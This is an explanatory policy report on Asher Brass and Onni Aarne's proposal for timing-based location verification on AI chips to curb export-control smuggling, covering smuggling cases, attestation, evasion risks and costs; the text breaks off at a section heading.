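# Asher Brass on hardware-enabled mechanisms and on-chip security for AI chips

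## Who is Asher Brass, and what problem are on-chip security features meant to solve?

Asher Brass is a researcher on the compute governance team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on the governance of advanced AI. The team studies how governments might oversee AI through the hardware it runs on. That hardware is mostly AI chips, the high-performance data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, US export controls have banned sales of advanced AI chips to China and certain other buyers, or required a licence for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces these rules. BIS can approve or refuse a sale, but it has no dependable way to learn where a chip is a year later, and Brass's work on chips concerns this problem.

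He came to the subject from cybersecurity. According to his IAPS staff profile (*Asher Brass*), he led the cyber analysis team at Cynerio, a start-up that secures medical devices. He has also been a cybersecurity officer in Unit 8200 of the Israeli Military Intelligence Directorate and a senior technological researcher at the Israeli Prime Minister's Office. He has a degree in political science and international relations from the Open University of Israel.

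Brass's public record on chips consists of one paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which he wrote in 2024 with Onni Aarne. On its *Compute Policy* page, IAPS describes both as experts on location verification. The only other item IAPS lists under Brass's name, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, concerns the safety information AI developers could share with governments, industry and civil society. Brass and Aarne offer the chip paper as an initial introduction. They compare methods, roughly estimate the cost and work through one example, but leave the detailed cryptographic design to later research. Much of the evidence on smuggling since then comes from others, including some of Brass's colleagues.

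### The enforcement gap

An export licence approves a buyer and a destination before anything ships. Afterwards, BIS follows up largely through documents, leads and in-person visits. Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 that officials had no way to get accurate and reliable information about where controlled chips were running.

The agency's small size makes this worse. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the enforcement unit had 299 positions and stationed 25 officials overseas, and those people cover every kind of controlled good, from chipmaking equipment to design software. Kessler asked Congress for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. Meanwhile, BIS has become much harsher with the offenders it does find, and its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324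 million in 2025.

Smugglers commonly work through a company in a third country. The company, which faces no ban itself, orders the servers, signs papers naming itself as the end user, and passes the goods on to China. It may be little more than a shell, with an office but no data centre. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace such routes. The report covers purchases by universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia, and the ownership structure behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

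A 2026 prosecution describes the method in unusual detail. In March, Manhattan prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) alleges that the men had a Southeast Asian company order servers as though for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, then delivered them to the company elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April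 and May 2025.

The manufacturer's own auditors and the Commerce Department both asked to see the servers. Prosecutors say that for these visits the defendants set out "dummy" servers, non-working replicas they had made by the thousand. Before the government inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to lift serial-number stickers and attaching them to the dummies. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

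Inspectors who check serial numbers on stickers can confirm where the stickers are, but not necessarily where the hardware is. A simple calculation of power needs might have raised suspicion sooner. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total.

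Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023), Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird judged that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent" and might grow, which it did. The best current estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

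Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating it in two ways. On the export side, its researchers added up the publicly alleged smuggling cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered the total to account for possibly false allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one probably handles, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but the export-side estimate depends heavily on a guess about the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers used a central value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%.

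Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and the second is in dispute. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China, so clearing Megaspeed would lower its estimate but would not invalidate it. Either way, the audit suggests that it is hard to keep track of chips by sending people to count them.

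Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (2026). Two countries' trade records seldom match exactly, and the gap doesn't show what the goods were or who was responsible, but $3 billion is a large gap to attribute to differences in record-keeping.

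Chinese companies get restricted chips through smuggling, but also by renting them over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia. Renting has generally been legal so long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. Location features might help enforce export controls only against smuggling, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

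Nvidia has recently begun to close part of the gap itself. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether they are at authorised locations (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). In 2024, Brass and Aarne favoured this approach of timing a chip's communications. However, the requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it does not cover a university that buys servers, as in one of the routes Kondi traced.

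### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism, or on-chip mechanism, is a function built into a chip or its firmware that serves a security or governance purpose. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the chip's control processors, and a manufacturer can update it after sale. These mechanisms vary widely in how much control they take from the chip's owner.

The mildest kind of on-chip security feature only reports information about the chip, which keeps working whatever the result. In remote attestation, the chip proves its identity by using a secret key stored inside it to answer a challenge from a distant computer. A dummy server with the right label would fail this test. The same method can verify the chip's state, such as the software it is running. To check the chip's location, a trusted server at a known place times its authenticated reply. A quick reply means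 that the chip cannot be far away.

Stronger mechanisms restrict how a chip operates. Region locking disables or slows a chip whose location is forbidden or cannot be verified, for example by reducing the speed at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. An operating licence goes further, because the chip stops unless it holds a valid permit. Brass and Aarne mention both as steps that regulators could take later, but their paper does not cover how to design region locking. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location verification mechanism on export-controlled chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

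Ordinary products already have functions similar to all of these. Brass and Aarne's example for attestation is the register of stolen phones. Every mobile phone has a unique identification number, the IMEI, which it transmits in encrypted form when it joins a network. The network checks the number against a blocklist on a Central Equipment Identity Register and blocks the phone from connecting if someone has reported it stolen.

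The comparison with phones is useful but inexact in two ways. On some handsets a thief can rewrite the IMEI, whereas an AI chip would have to prove its identity with a key that its owner cannot read or copy. Blocklisting works because a phone is nearly worthless without a network, but an AI chip can train a model in a sealed building without ever contacting a regulator's server. A chip register on its own therefore gives the authorities information, but they would need something like region locking to refuse service as a phone network can. Many ink cartridges are already region-locked and work only in printers sold for the same region.

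There are closer precedents in data centres. Cloud customers with sensitive material can use confidential computing, a hardware protection that isolates data and code while in use and lets the customer check that it is on. Nvidia built this kind of protection into the H100 for commercial reasons, and Brass and Aarne think it could probably support location checks as well. The timing method also has a commercial origin, as researchers designed most of the published schemes for cloud customers whose contracts require their data to stay in a particular country and who suspect the provider of moving it somewhere cheaper. Such a provider wants to save money and has a reputation to lose. Brass and Aarne warn that a determined chip smuggler is a different sort of opponent, and that the older schemes do not account for one.

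### The 2024 paper and its five uses

In January 2024 Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published *Secure, Governable Chips* with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They made the general case for on-chip mechanisms and sorted potential attackers by budget and fear of discovery. Minimally adversarial owners spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid getting caught. Covertly adversarial owners will spend a good deal but still want to stay hidden, and openly adversarial owners spend heavily and do not mind being discovered. Brass and Aarne later applied this scheme to a single mechanism, location verification. Their examples of covert adversaries include international shell companies, a description that fits the buyer in the Super Micro indictment.

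Brass and Aarne name five things that regulators could do with verified locations:

1. Verify that a chip is not in a particular place, such as China. A failed check would also give investigators a lead on the shipping firms and front companies that handled the chip.
2. Verify that a chip is in the particular place where it should be. This requires a chip registry, a central record of each chip's identity, owner and expected location.
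3. Locate a chip without knowing in advance where it might be. Regulators could then spot large clusters of chips, which may be a sign that somebody is training a big model.
4. Discover chips whose reporting is suspicious. A chip may never report, may report for a while and then fall silent, or may give an impossible position in the middle of the Pacific.
5. Discover chips that have probably moved. If the usual reply time to a given server suddenly grows or shrinks, the chip may have changed buildings, although a change in the network can have the same effect.

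Some of these uses are much harder than others. Finding an unknown cluster requires a position accurate to within several kilometres, but timing over the internet gives errors of about ten to a thousand kilometres. Showing that a chip registered in Tokyo is not in China requires only an upper limit on its distance from a server in Osaka. Brass and Aarne treat this narrower task as a separate "anti-smuggling" problem and think the feature is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

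This use also fits the Super Micro case best. If the real servers had carried such a feature, they would have responded too slowly from China or not at all. BIS would then have had grounds for suspicion before its officer reached the warehouse, unless the smugglers had found a way to falsify the timing as well as the stickers.

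## What can existing AI chips already prove about themselves?

An AI chip can already use remote attestation to prove which chip it is and what firmware it is running, but not where it is. Brass and Aarne propose checking its location by timing how long it takes to reply to a message.

### Identity and state

Attestation uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs messages with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. A check then works like this:

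1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number.
2. The chip measures its own state, mainly by computing short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, and the certificate against the manufacturer's.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values for approved firmware.

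The random number prevents replay. Without it, an owner could record one good reply, sell the chip, and send the recording to every later verifier.

Nvidia runs such a service commercially. When it made its Fleet Intelligence tool generally available in May 2026, Nvidia explained that a small program on the server collects the measurements, which the chip signs using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. The program sends them to the company's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates for each new firmware build and returns a pass or a fail, so a genuine chip with altered firmware would fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks for it.

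Nvidia developed this technology for confidential computing. When confidential computing is on, an H100 or a chip from the newer Blackwell generation processes the customer's data in a trusted execution environment, which the server's operator cannot read. The customer uses attestation to check that this protection is on.

The secrecy comes with a protected key, a processor on the chip that can sign messages, and a service that checks the signatures. Export officials could use all three, though they have little need for the secrecy itself.

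Passing the check does not show where a chip is, because a chip running approved firmware would return the same result in Shanghai as in Singapore. The certificate identifies the chip but not its current owner, so an investigator would need a chip registry to find out who bought it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors chips from the H100's generation, Hopper, but performs attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. This seems to be a limit of the product, not the hardware, since the H100 already uses attestation for confidential computing. For now, an H100 owner who installs the tool provides weaker evidence than a Blackwell owner does.

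### What a location check needs from the chip

Brass and Aarne give a fairly short list of requirements for the chip:

- **A protected key.** Each chip needs its own secret key, stored in a security module that the owner cannot read.
- **A limited interface.** The rest of the chip must be able to pass in a challenge and get back a signed reply, without reaching the key.
- **Communication software.** An application has to exchange messages with the landmarks, the trusted servers at known locations that time the replies.
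- **A source of time.** This can be a clock on the chip, a time service on the internet, or simply the landmark's own clock.

They wrote in 2024 that existing chips from Nvidia and AMD have security modules that could "likely" support this through a firmware update. Their evidence is better for Nvidia than for AMD. Nvidia's chips contain control processors, code-named Peregrine, that can perform cryptographic operations, and the H100 also has a trusted execution environment. They inferred that AMD's chips probably contain some kind of security processor, which could probably support this too.

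It matters whether firmware is enough, because a manufacturer can send new firmware to chips it has already sold, whereas a new circuit would help only with future chips. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025).

A feature that only reports a chip's location doesn't need a clock on the chip, because the landmark uses its own clock to record when its challenge leaves and when the reply arrives. Region locking would be more demanding because, as Brass and Aarne point out, a chip that enforces its own restrictions may need a reliable internal clock to track how long ago it last verified its location.

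The communication software also poses a difficulty, because Nvidia's AI chips mostly cannot run the verification procedure themselves. They are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are specialised for doing many calculations in parallel, so the server's general-purpose processor, or CPU, has to run the procedure for them. In a later IAPS outline that builds on the 2024 paper, the CPU opens an encrypted connection to a landmark, passes each challenge to the GPU, and sends back the GPU's signed answer.

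The CPU must relay these messages without signing them, because the owner controls the CPU and can run any program on it. If the CPU could copy the GPU's key, a smuggler could leave a cheap server with the copied key in Tokyo and run the GPU in Shanghai. The landmark would then measure the distance to the server instead of the GPU. Some newer products place the CPU and GPU together, which the IAPS outline describes as extra security because it limits how far apart the two can be.

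Cloud companies have a related problem, since a customer who trusts the GPU also needs to trust the machine around it. Intel's "composite attestation" service addresses this by checking the CPU's evidence, forwarding the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and combining both results in a single token. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. A location scheme built on the same services would also be vulnerable to outages, so officials would need to tell whether a chip had failed to prove its identity or a verification service was down.

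### From reply time to distance

No signal in an optical fibre travels faster than light does in glass, which is about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply time therefore sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark:

D = 200 × T

Here D is the maximum distance in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. The landmark measures the round-trip time and halves it to get T. The limit holds even if traffic is slower in one direction, because neither leg can be faster than light in fibre, so their average can't be either.

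The reply time gives only a maximum distance, because a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a bad connection. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. In one of Brass and Aarne's examples, a message from Moscow to New York goes through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. They also found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. The formula gives a limit of 35,600 kilometres for the Shanghai measurement, which rules out no location because no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart.

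The main example uses real network data to compare two hypothetical chips. A Japanese company buys both, installs one in Tokyo, and resells the other to a Chinese company that runs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. The distance limits at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, are calculated from the same times.

| Chip's true location | One-way time to Osaka | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
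|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km |

At fibre speed, the Tokyo chip can be no more than 933 kilometres from Osaka, so it cannot be in China. The nearest Chinese territory, the corner of Jilin province where China, Russia and North Korea meet, is about 960 kilometres away in a straight line. Part of North Korea is within the 933-kilometre limit, but Brass and Aarne consider it extremely unlikely that a machine there could reach Osaka in under five milliseconds. The second chip could be in China, or in South Korea, Taiwan or anywhere in Japan, so its slow reply justifies an investigation but proves nothing by itself.

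The Tokyo chip passes by only about 25 kilometres, a thinner margin than it appears in the example. The 4.665 milliseconds is an average time between two data centres and excludes any work by the chip. In a real check, the time the GPU takes to sign its answer and the CPU takes to relay it would count as travel time. Each extra millisecond in the round trip would add 100 kilometres to the limit, so a delay of about a quarter of a millisecond would put Jilin back inside the circle. However, the IAPS outline has landmarks repeat the measurement, typically 20 times, and keep the shortest result, which would recover some of the margin because congestion can only lengthen a reply.

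Radio and laser links through air or space also carry signals faster than fibre does, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a well-equipped smuggler could in principle keep a chip farther away than the formula allows and still pass the check. Brass and Aarne suggest that the calculation could use the vacuum speed if this became a serious concern, because nothing can travel faster. The Tokyo chip would then fail, because its limit of 1,400 kilometres would include both Jilin and Shanghai, the latter about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka.

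They call it a false negative when a chip is where it should be but cannot prove it. After a moderate amount of experimenting with real landmark times, they thought this might happen in more than half of cases if the check assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. BIS is short of staff, so a check that most honest owners fail would be of little use to it.

Closer landmarks would help a great deal. To pass at vacuum speed, a chip must answer the Osaka landmark within about 3.2 milliseconds one way. Tokyo is only 400 kilometres from Osaka, and a direct fibre would take two milliseconds, but the ordinary route takes more than twice as long and so exceeds the limit. A landmark in Tokyo would be nearly 1,100 kilometres from China and could allow about 3.6 milliseconds, which chips in the city should easily meet. Brass and Aarne left Tokyo without a landmark for the exercise. For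 a real system, they recommend about one per major city or subregion in East Asia, and many fewer in places far from any restricted country, such as South America.

Calibration can also make the estimates much tighter, because real traffic is usually a lot slower than light in fibre. In the IAPS outline, landmarks regularly time their messages to one another. Since their locations are known, these timings show how far a message usually gets in a given time on the region's networks. A curve that about 95% of the observed distances fall below then replaces the fixed speed. But about one observation in 20 still falls beyond the curve, so officials would be relying on a statistical judgement rather than a physical limit. The outline therefore recommends flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days.

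These methods can be quite accurate. The outline cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. That is precise enough to check which country a chip is in, except near a border. However, researchers developed these methods for other networked systems, and according to the outline, their accuracy in the countries that matter for smuggling still needs testing.

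### The dispute over feasibility

Later events have mostly supported Brass and Aarne's claim that existing chips could do this, but nobody has yet shown publicly how well it works on a large scale.

According to Transformer, a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 had succeeded by 2025, using servers from Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key. The demonstration is good evidence that the parts work together. However, Transformer's brief account gives no error rates, and one successful test cannot show how often compliant chips would fail on networks around the world.

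The Chip Security Act would give manufacturers 180 days after enactment to comply. Some critics call this unrealistic because redesigning a chip takes years. Their objection is strong if the required feature needs new hardware, but much weaker if it needs only firmware. By one IAPS estimate, a rollout could take as little as six months.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location verification software. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, customers could choose to install the software, which used the chips' confidential computing features and measured delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. It would come to Blackwell chips first. Brass and Aarne had described a similar method almost two years earlier, but Nvidia used software on the server and apparently did not need to change the firmware.

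Nvidia was more guarded in its own announcement. It presented the tool as an optional way to monitor power use, temperature and errors across data centres, and did not mention measuring distance by timing. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide for the server program, a machine's "compute zone" is an optional label that the customer types in during set-up and can later overwrite. A label reading "Singapore" therefore doesn't prove where the machine is unless something else confirms it, such as the timing that Reuters described.

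Meanwhile, the industry's public position hardened. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a technical feasibility review before it passed any law. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, has given a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". According to the same summary, the bill's toughest option would require a chip to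 signal its location when it comes online.

Foster's account is weak evidence on its own because he is promoting the bill, he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. But when Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds less than three weeks later, it described Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider overhaul as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

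Location verification seems feasible for Nvidia's recent chips, since Nvidia is about to require it of some customers. The association's claim that it is infeasible may be stronger for other manufacturers' chips, which may lack the same security features, and for older chips such as the H100, on which Fleet Intelligence does not yet perform attestation. "Untested" is still a fair criticism of any system meant to cover every exported chip. Many owners of the chips that Fleet Intelligence already covers presumably have no reason to lie about where the chips are, so Nvidia could use those chips to measure how often its timing check gives the right country and how often it wrongly raises an alarm. Publishing the results would give Congress a much better basis for deciding whether to make such checks compulsory.

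## How well would these features hold up against a determined smuggler?

A smuggler who has an AI chip usually controls the server around it and its internet connection too, and can tamper with any of them. Brass and Aarne match the protection that a location check needs to the three classes of adversary from Aarne, Fist and Withers:

| Class | Behaviour | Example | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
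| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and badly wants to avoid discovery | A US technology company | Basic security measures |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends a good deal but still wants to stay hidden | An international shell company | Exceptionally secure software or hardware |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and does not mind discovery | A rogue state or its intelligence agency | Provably secure software or hardware |

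For the first class, GPS would probably be good enough, because these companies would gain little by faking a location and could lose a lot. It is also far more precise than timing, with errors of about 3 to 100 metres. But civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and an ordinary receiver cannot distinguish false signals from real ones. One research team built a working GPS spoofer for about $200, and another steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. GPS reception is also poor in data centres.

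Methods based on network addresses have a similar weakness. They look up where an internet address is supposed to be, or which wireless transmitters are nearby, and an owner can make a chip appear elsewhere by routing its traffic through another country. Brass and Aarne therefore reject both approaches for use against covert or open adversaries. A timing check is harder to fool because the landmark measures the time itself.

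GPS might still have a supporting role. The IAPS outline that builds on the 2024 paper suggests adding authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, at data centres near a restricted country. Owners would have to install antennas, and Brass and Aarne warn that someone might be able to record and replay even encrypted signals.

### Two location problems

The harder by far of the two tasks timing could be used for is the "general geolocation problem", which is to find a chip without knowing in advance where it might be. The chip's reply time to each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. An owner who changes the reply times can enlarge or move that area. In one experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.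 They conclude that even the best timing methods would not always locate a chip held by a covert or open adversary.

The "anti-smuggling" problem is only to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. The chip must reply quickly to pass, so an owner who adds delay just leaves it unverified. Brass and Aarne therefore recommend a hard time limit and favour adding this narrower check, even though the general problem remains unsolved.

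To pass the check falsely, a smuggler would have to make replies faster, which is much harder than slowing them down. In the Osaka example, a chip must answer within about 4.8 milliseconds each way to rule out China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. A straight fibre from Shanghai would take 6.8 milliseconds. If the limit assumes this maximum speed, no fibre line can make a chip look closer than it is, although Brass and Aarne worry that a fast private line could.

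Their worry applies more to calibrated limits. These assume the usual speed of the region's internet traffic, so a smuggler with an unusually fast connection could appear nearer the landmark. Officials would have to choose between a physical limit that many chips that haven't been smuggled would fail and a calibrated limit that is easier to cheat.

A chip's location is hard to verify near a border under either kind of limit. Kaliningrad, a Russian territory, is only about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the chip's reply within one millisecond of sending its request, and the chip could take much of that time to sign its answer.

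### Stolen keys and corrupted landmarks

Timing also fails if a smuggler extracts a chip's private key, because a decoy could then respond in the chip's place. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) warned that designers of commercial chip security do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a smuggler would have. The report estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection, so a location feature that arrives sooner through a firmware update would have to rely on weaker defences.

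*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by their physical quirks instead of their keys, since no two GPUs leave the factory exactly alike. In the test, different parts of a GPU race to add to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a fingerprint. The verifier sends a different starting number, or seed, each time, which changes the fingerprint and prevents old responses from being replayed. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it.

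They rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud service and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two against it. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

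Identifying one GPU out of 24 is much easier than identifying one out of several hundred thousand. Tee and Happel also say researchers still need to test whether fingerprints stay the same after shipping and at different temperatures, and whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to fake its fingerprint.

Speed may be a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, roughly 300 times as long as a message takes to go from Tokyo to Osaka and back. If the run time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance limit would be uncertain by 2,900 kilometres. The verifier could time a quick signed message and check the fingerprint separately, but then a decoy with a stolen key could answer the message while the real chip produced the fingerprint somewhere else. For now, better protection for the key looks more practical.

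An attacker could also take over the landmarks, which are ordinary servers. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks inside a hostile country are most at risk, but the anti-smuggling check doesn't need any there. The IAPS outline also recommends a calculation method that stays accurate when some landmarks give false readings.

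Besides the hard time limit, Brass and Aarne suggest two ways to make cheating harder:

- **A chip registry.** If officials know where each chip should be, a smuggler has to fake one particular place. Brass and Aarne think this would be reliably covert only within several hundred kilometres of the chip's true location, so a smuggler would need a supply of chips registered nearby.
- **More landmarks near high-risk areas.** These would give tighter limits and make false timings easier to notice, but they would cost more and give attackers more servers to target.

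The cost seems manageable. Brass and Aarne thought several dozen landmarks would be enough for the anti-smuggling check. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027.

### The spam-filter argument

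Brass and Aarne accept that sophisticated adversaries could probably get around these features. They compare an imperfect location check to an email spam filter, which is useful because it stops most low-effort spam, even though some skilled senders get through. They expect the check to deter minimal adversaries and probably covert ones, who would struggle to keep their false locations plausible all the time. It would not deter open adversaries, but they would have to spend money maintaining the deception and might sometimes make mistakes.

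The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a few large operations may account for most smuggling. Epoch AI lists 12 cases of alleged diversion, ranging from a college student with six chips to the Super Micro scheme. A filter that caught everyone except Super Micro and Megaspeed would have stopped only about a tenth of the computing power on the list. The list may exaggerate this concentration, since large cases attract more attention from prosecutors and journalists. Reporters also found dozens of vendors in China, many selling in small quantities.

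However, a large-scale smuggler isn't necessarily technically skilled. The Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with replicas and a hair dryer, neither of which would help forge a cryptographic signature. Large shipments also give investigators more chances to detect the smuggling. If investigators detected one chip in a hundred, a shipment of 10,000 would give them about 100 leads, any one of which could expose the buyer. The deception would also have to continue for as long as the chips were in use, long after the smuggler had sold them.

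More importantly, a reporting feature leaves the chip working, unlike a spam filter, which blocks the message. An openly adversarial owner could disconnect the chip from the internet and ignore the alarm. By then the shell company that bought it may no longer exist. The check would still help investigators trace the supplier and might prevent the next shipment, but it would not recover the first one.

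### False alarms

If more than half of honest chips failed the strict vacuum-speed limit, as Brass and Aarne suspected they might, smuggled chips would be hard to pick out among the failures. Suppose that 3% of chips are smuggled, roughly Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled share of the world's AI computing power, and that all of them fail. Out of 1,000 chips, 30 smuggled ones and 485 honest ones would fail, so only about one failure in 17 would involve smuggling. If just 5% of honest chips failed, more than one failure in three would. Investigating the failures might take less work than these figures imply, because chips in the same building share a connection and would often fail together, so one visit could clear thousands of them.

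The IAPS outline would flag only persistent failures, which should remove false alarms caused by temporary congestion. This would not help a data centre whose traffic always takes an indirect route, so the outline also suggests tracing the route and asking internet providers about it before opening a formal investigation.

The outline's accuracy figures, of about 100 kilometres in Europe and the United States, are encouraging, but they don't show how large the worst errors are, which matters most here because those errors cause false alarms. The European figure is a median, so up to half of the machines could have been further off. The European researchers also chose their 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines, and Southeast Asia may not offer such a good selection.

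### Chips in transit and storage

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it is installed, switched on and connected. Timing therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in the IAPS report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. This is a serious gap in a case like Super Micro's, where a location feature would have shown only that the chips had never reported from the buyer's data centre.

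A registry could set a deadline for each chip's first report, but a chip can miss it for an innocent reason. For instance, a timing check could not have settled the dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips if they were sitting in warehouses.

Despite this gap, Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "high", which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced entities linked to a state. They based the rating on judgement rather than tests. It seems too generous, because they acknowledge that faster connections and compromised landmarks could defeat the check, and they define "medium" as a method that a sophisticated actor has ways to evade.

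Their advice on how to use timing is more convincing. They recommend it as a first check, followed by video or in-person inspections when something looks wrong. Inspectors could switch on a sample of chips and verify their identities cryptographically.

BIS could check chips still in boxes by picking serial numbers at random from a registry and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald think this would be a small burden, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. A smuggler whose chips were already in China would have to bring the selected ones back within two days, even if decoys had passed the landmark checks.

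## Why start with a feature that reports, and not one that switches chips off?

A reporting feature can probably work on AI chips that companies already own, and a false alarm would leave the chip running. Brass and Aarne make only the first point, and they do not argue against kill switches, which let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely.

### What Brass and Aarne propose

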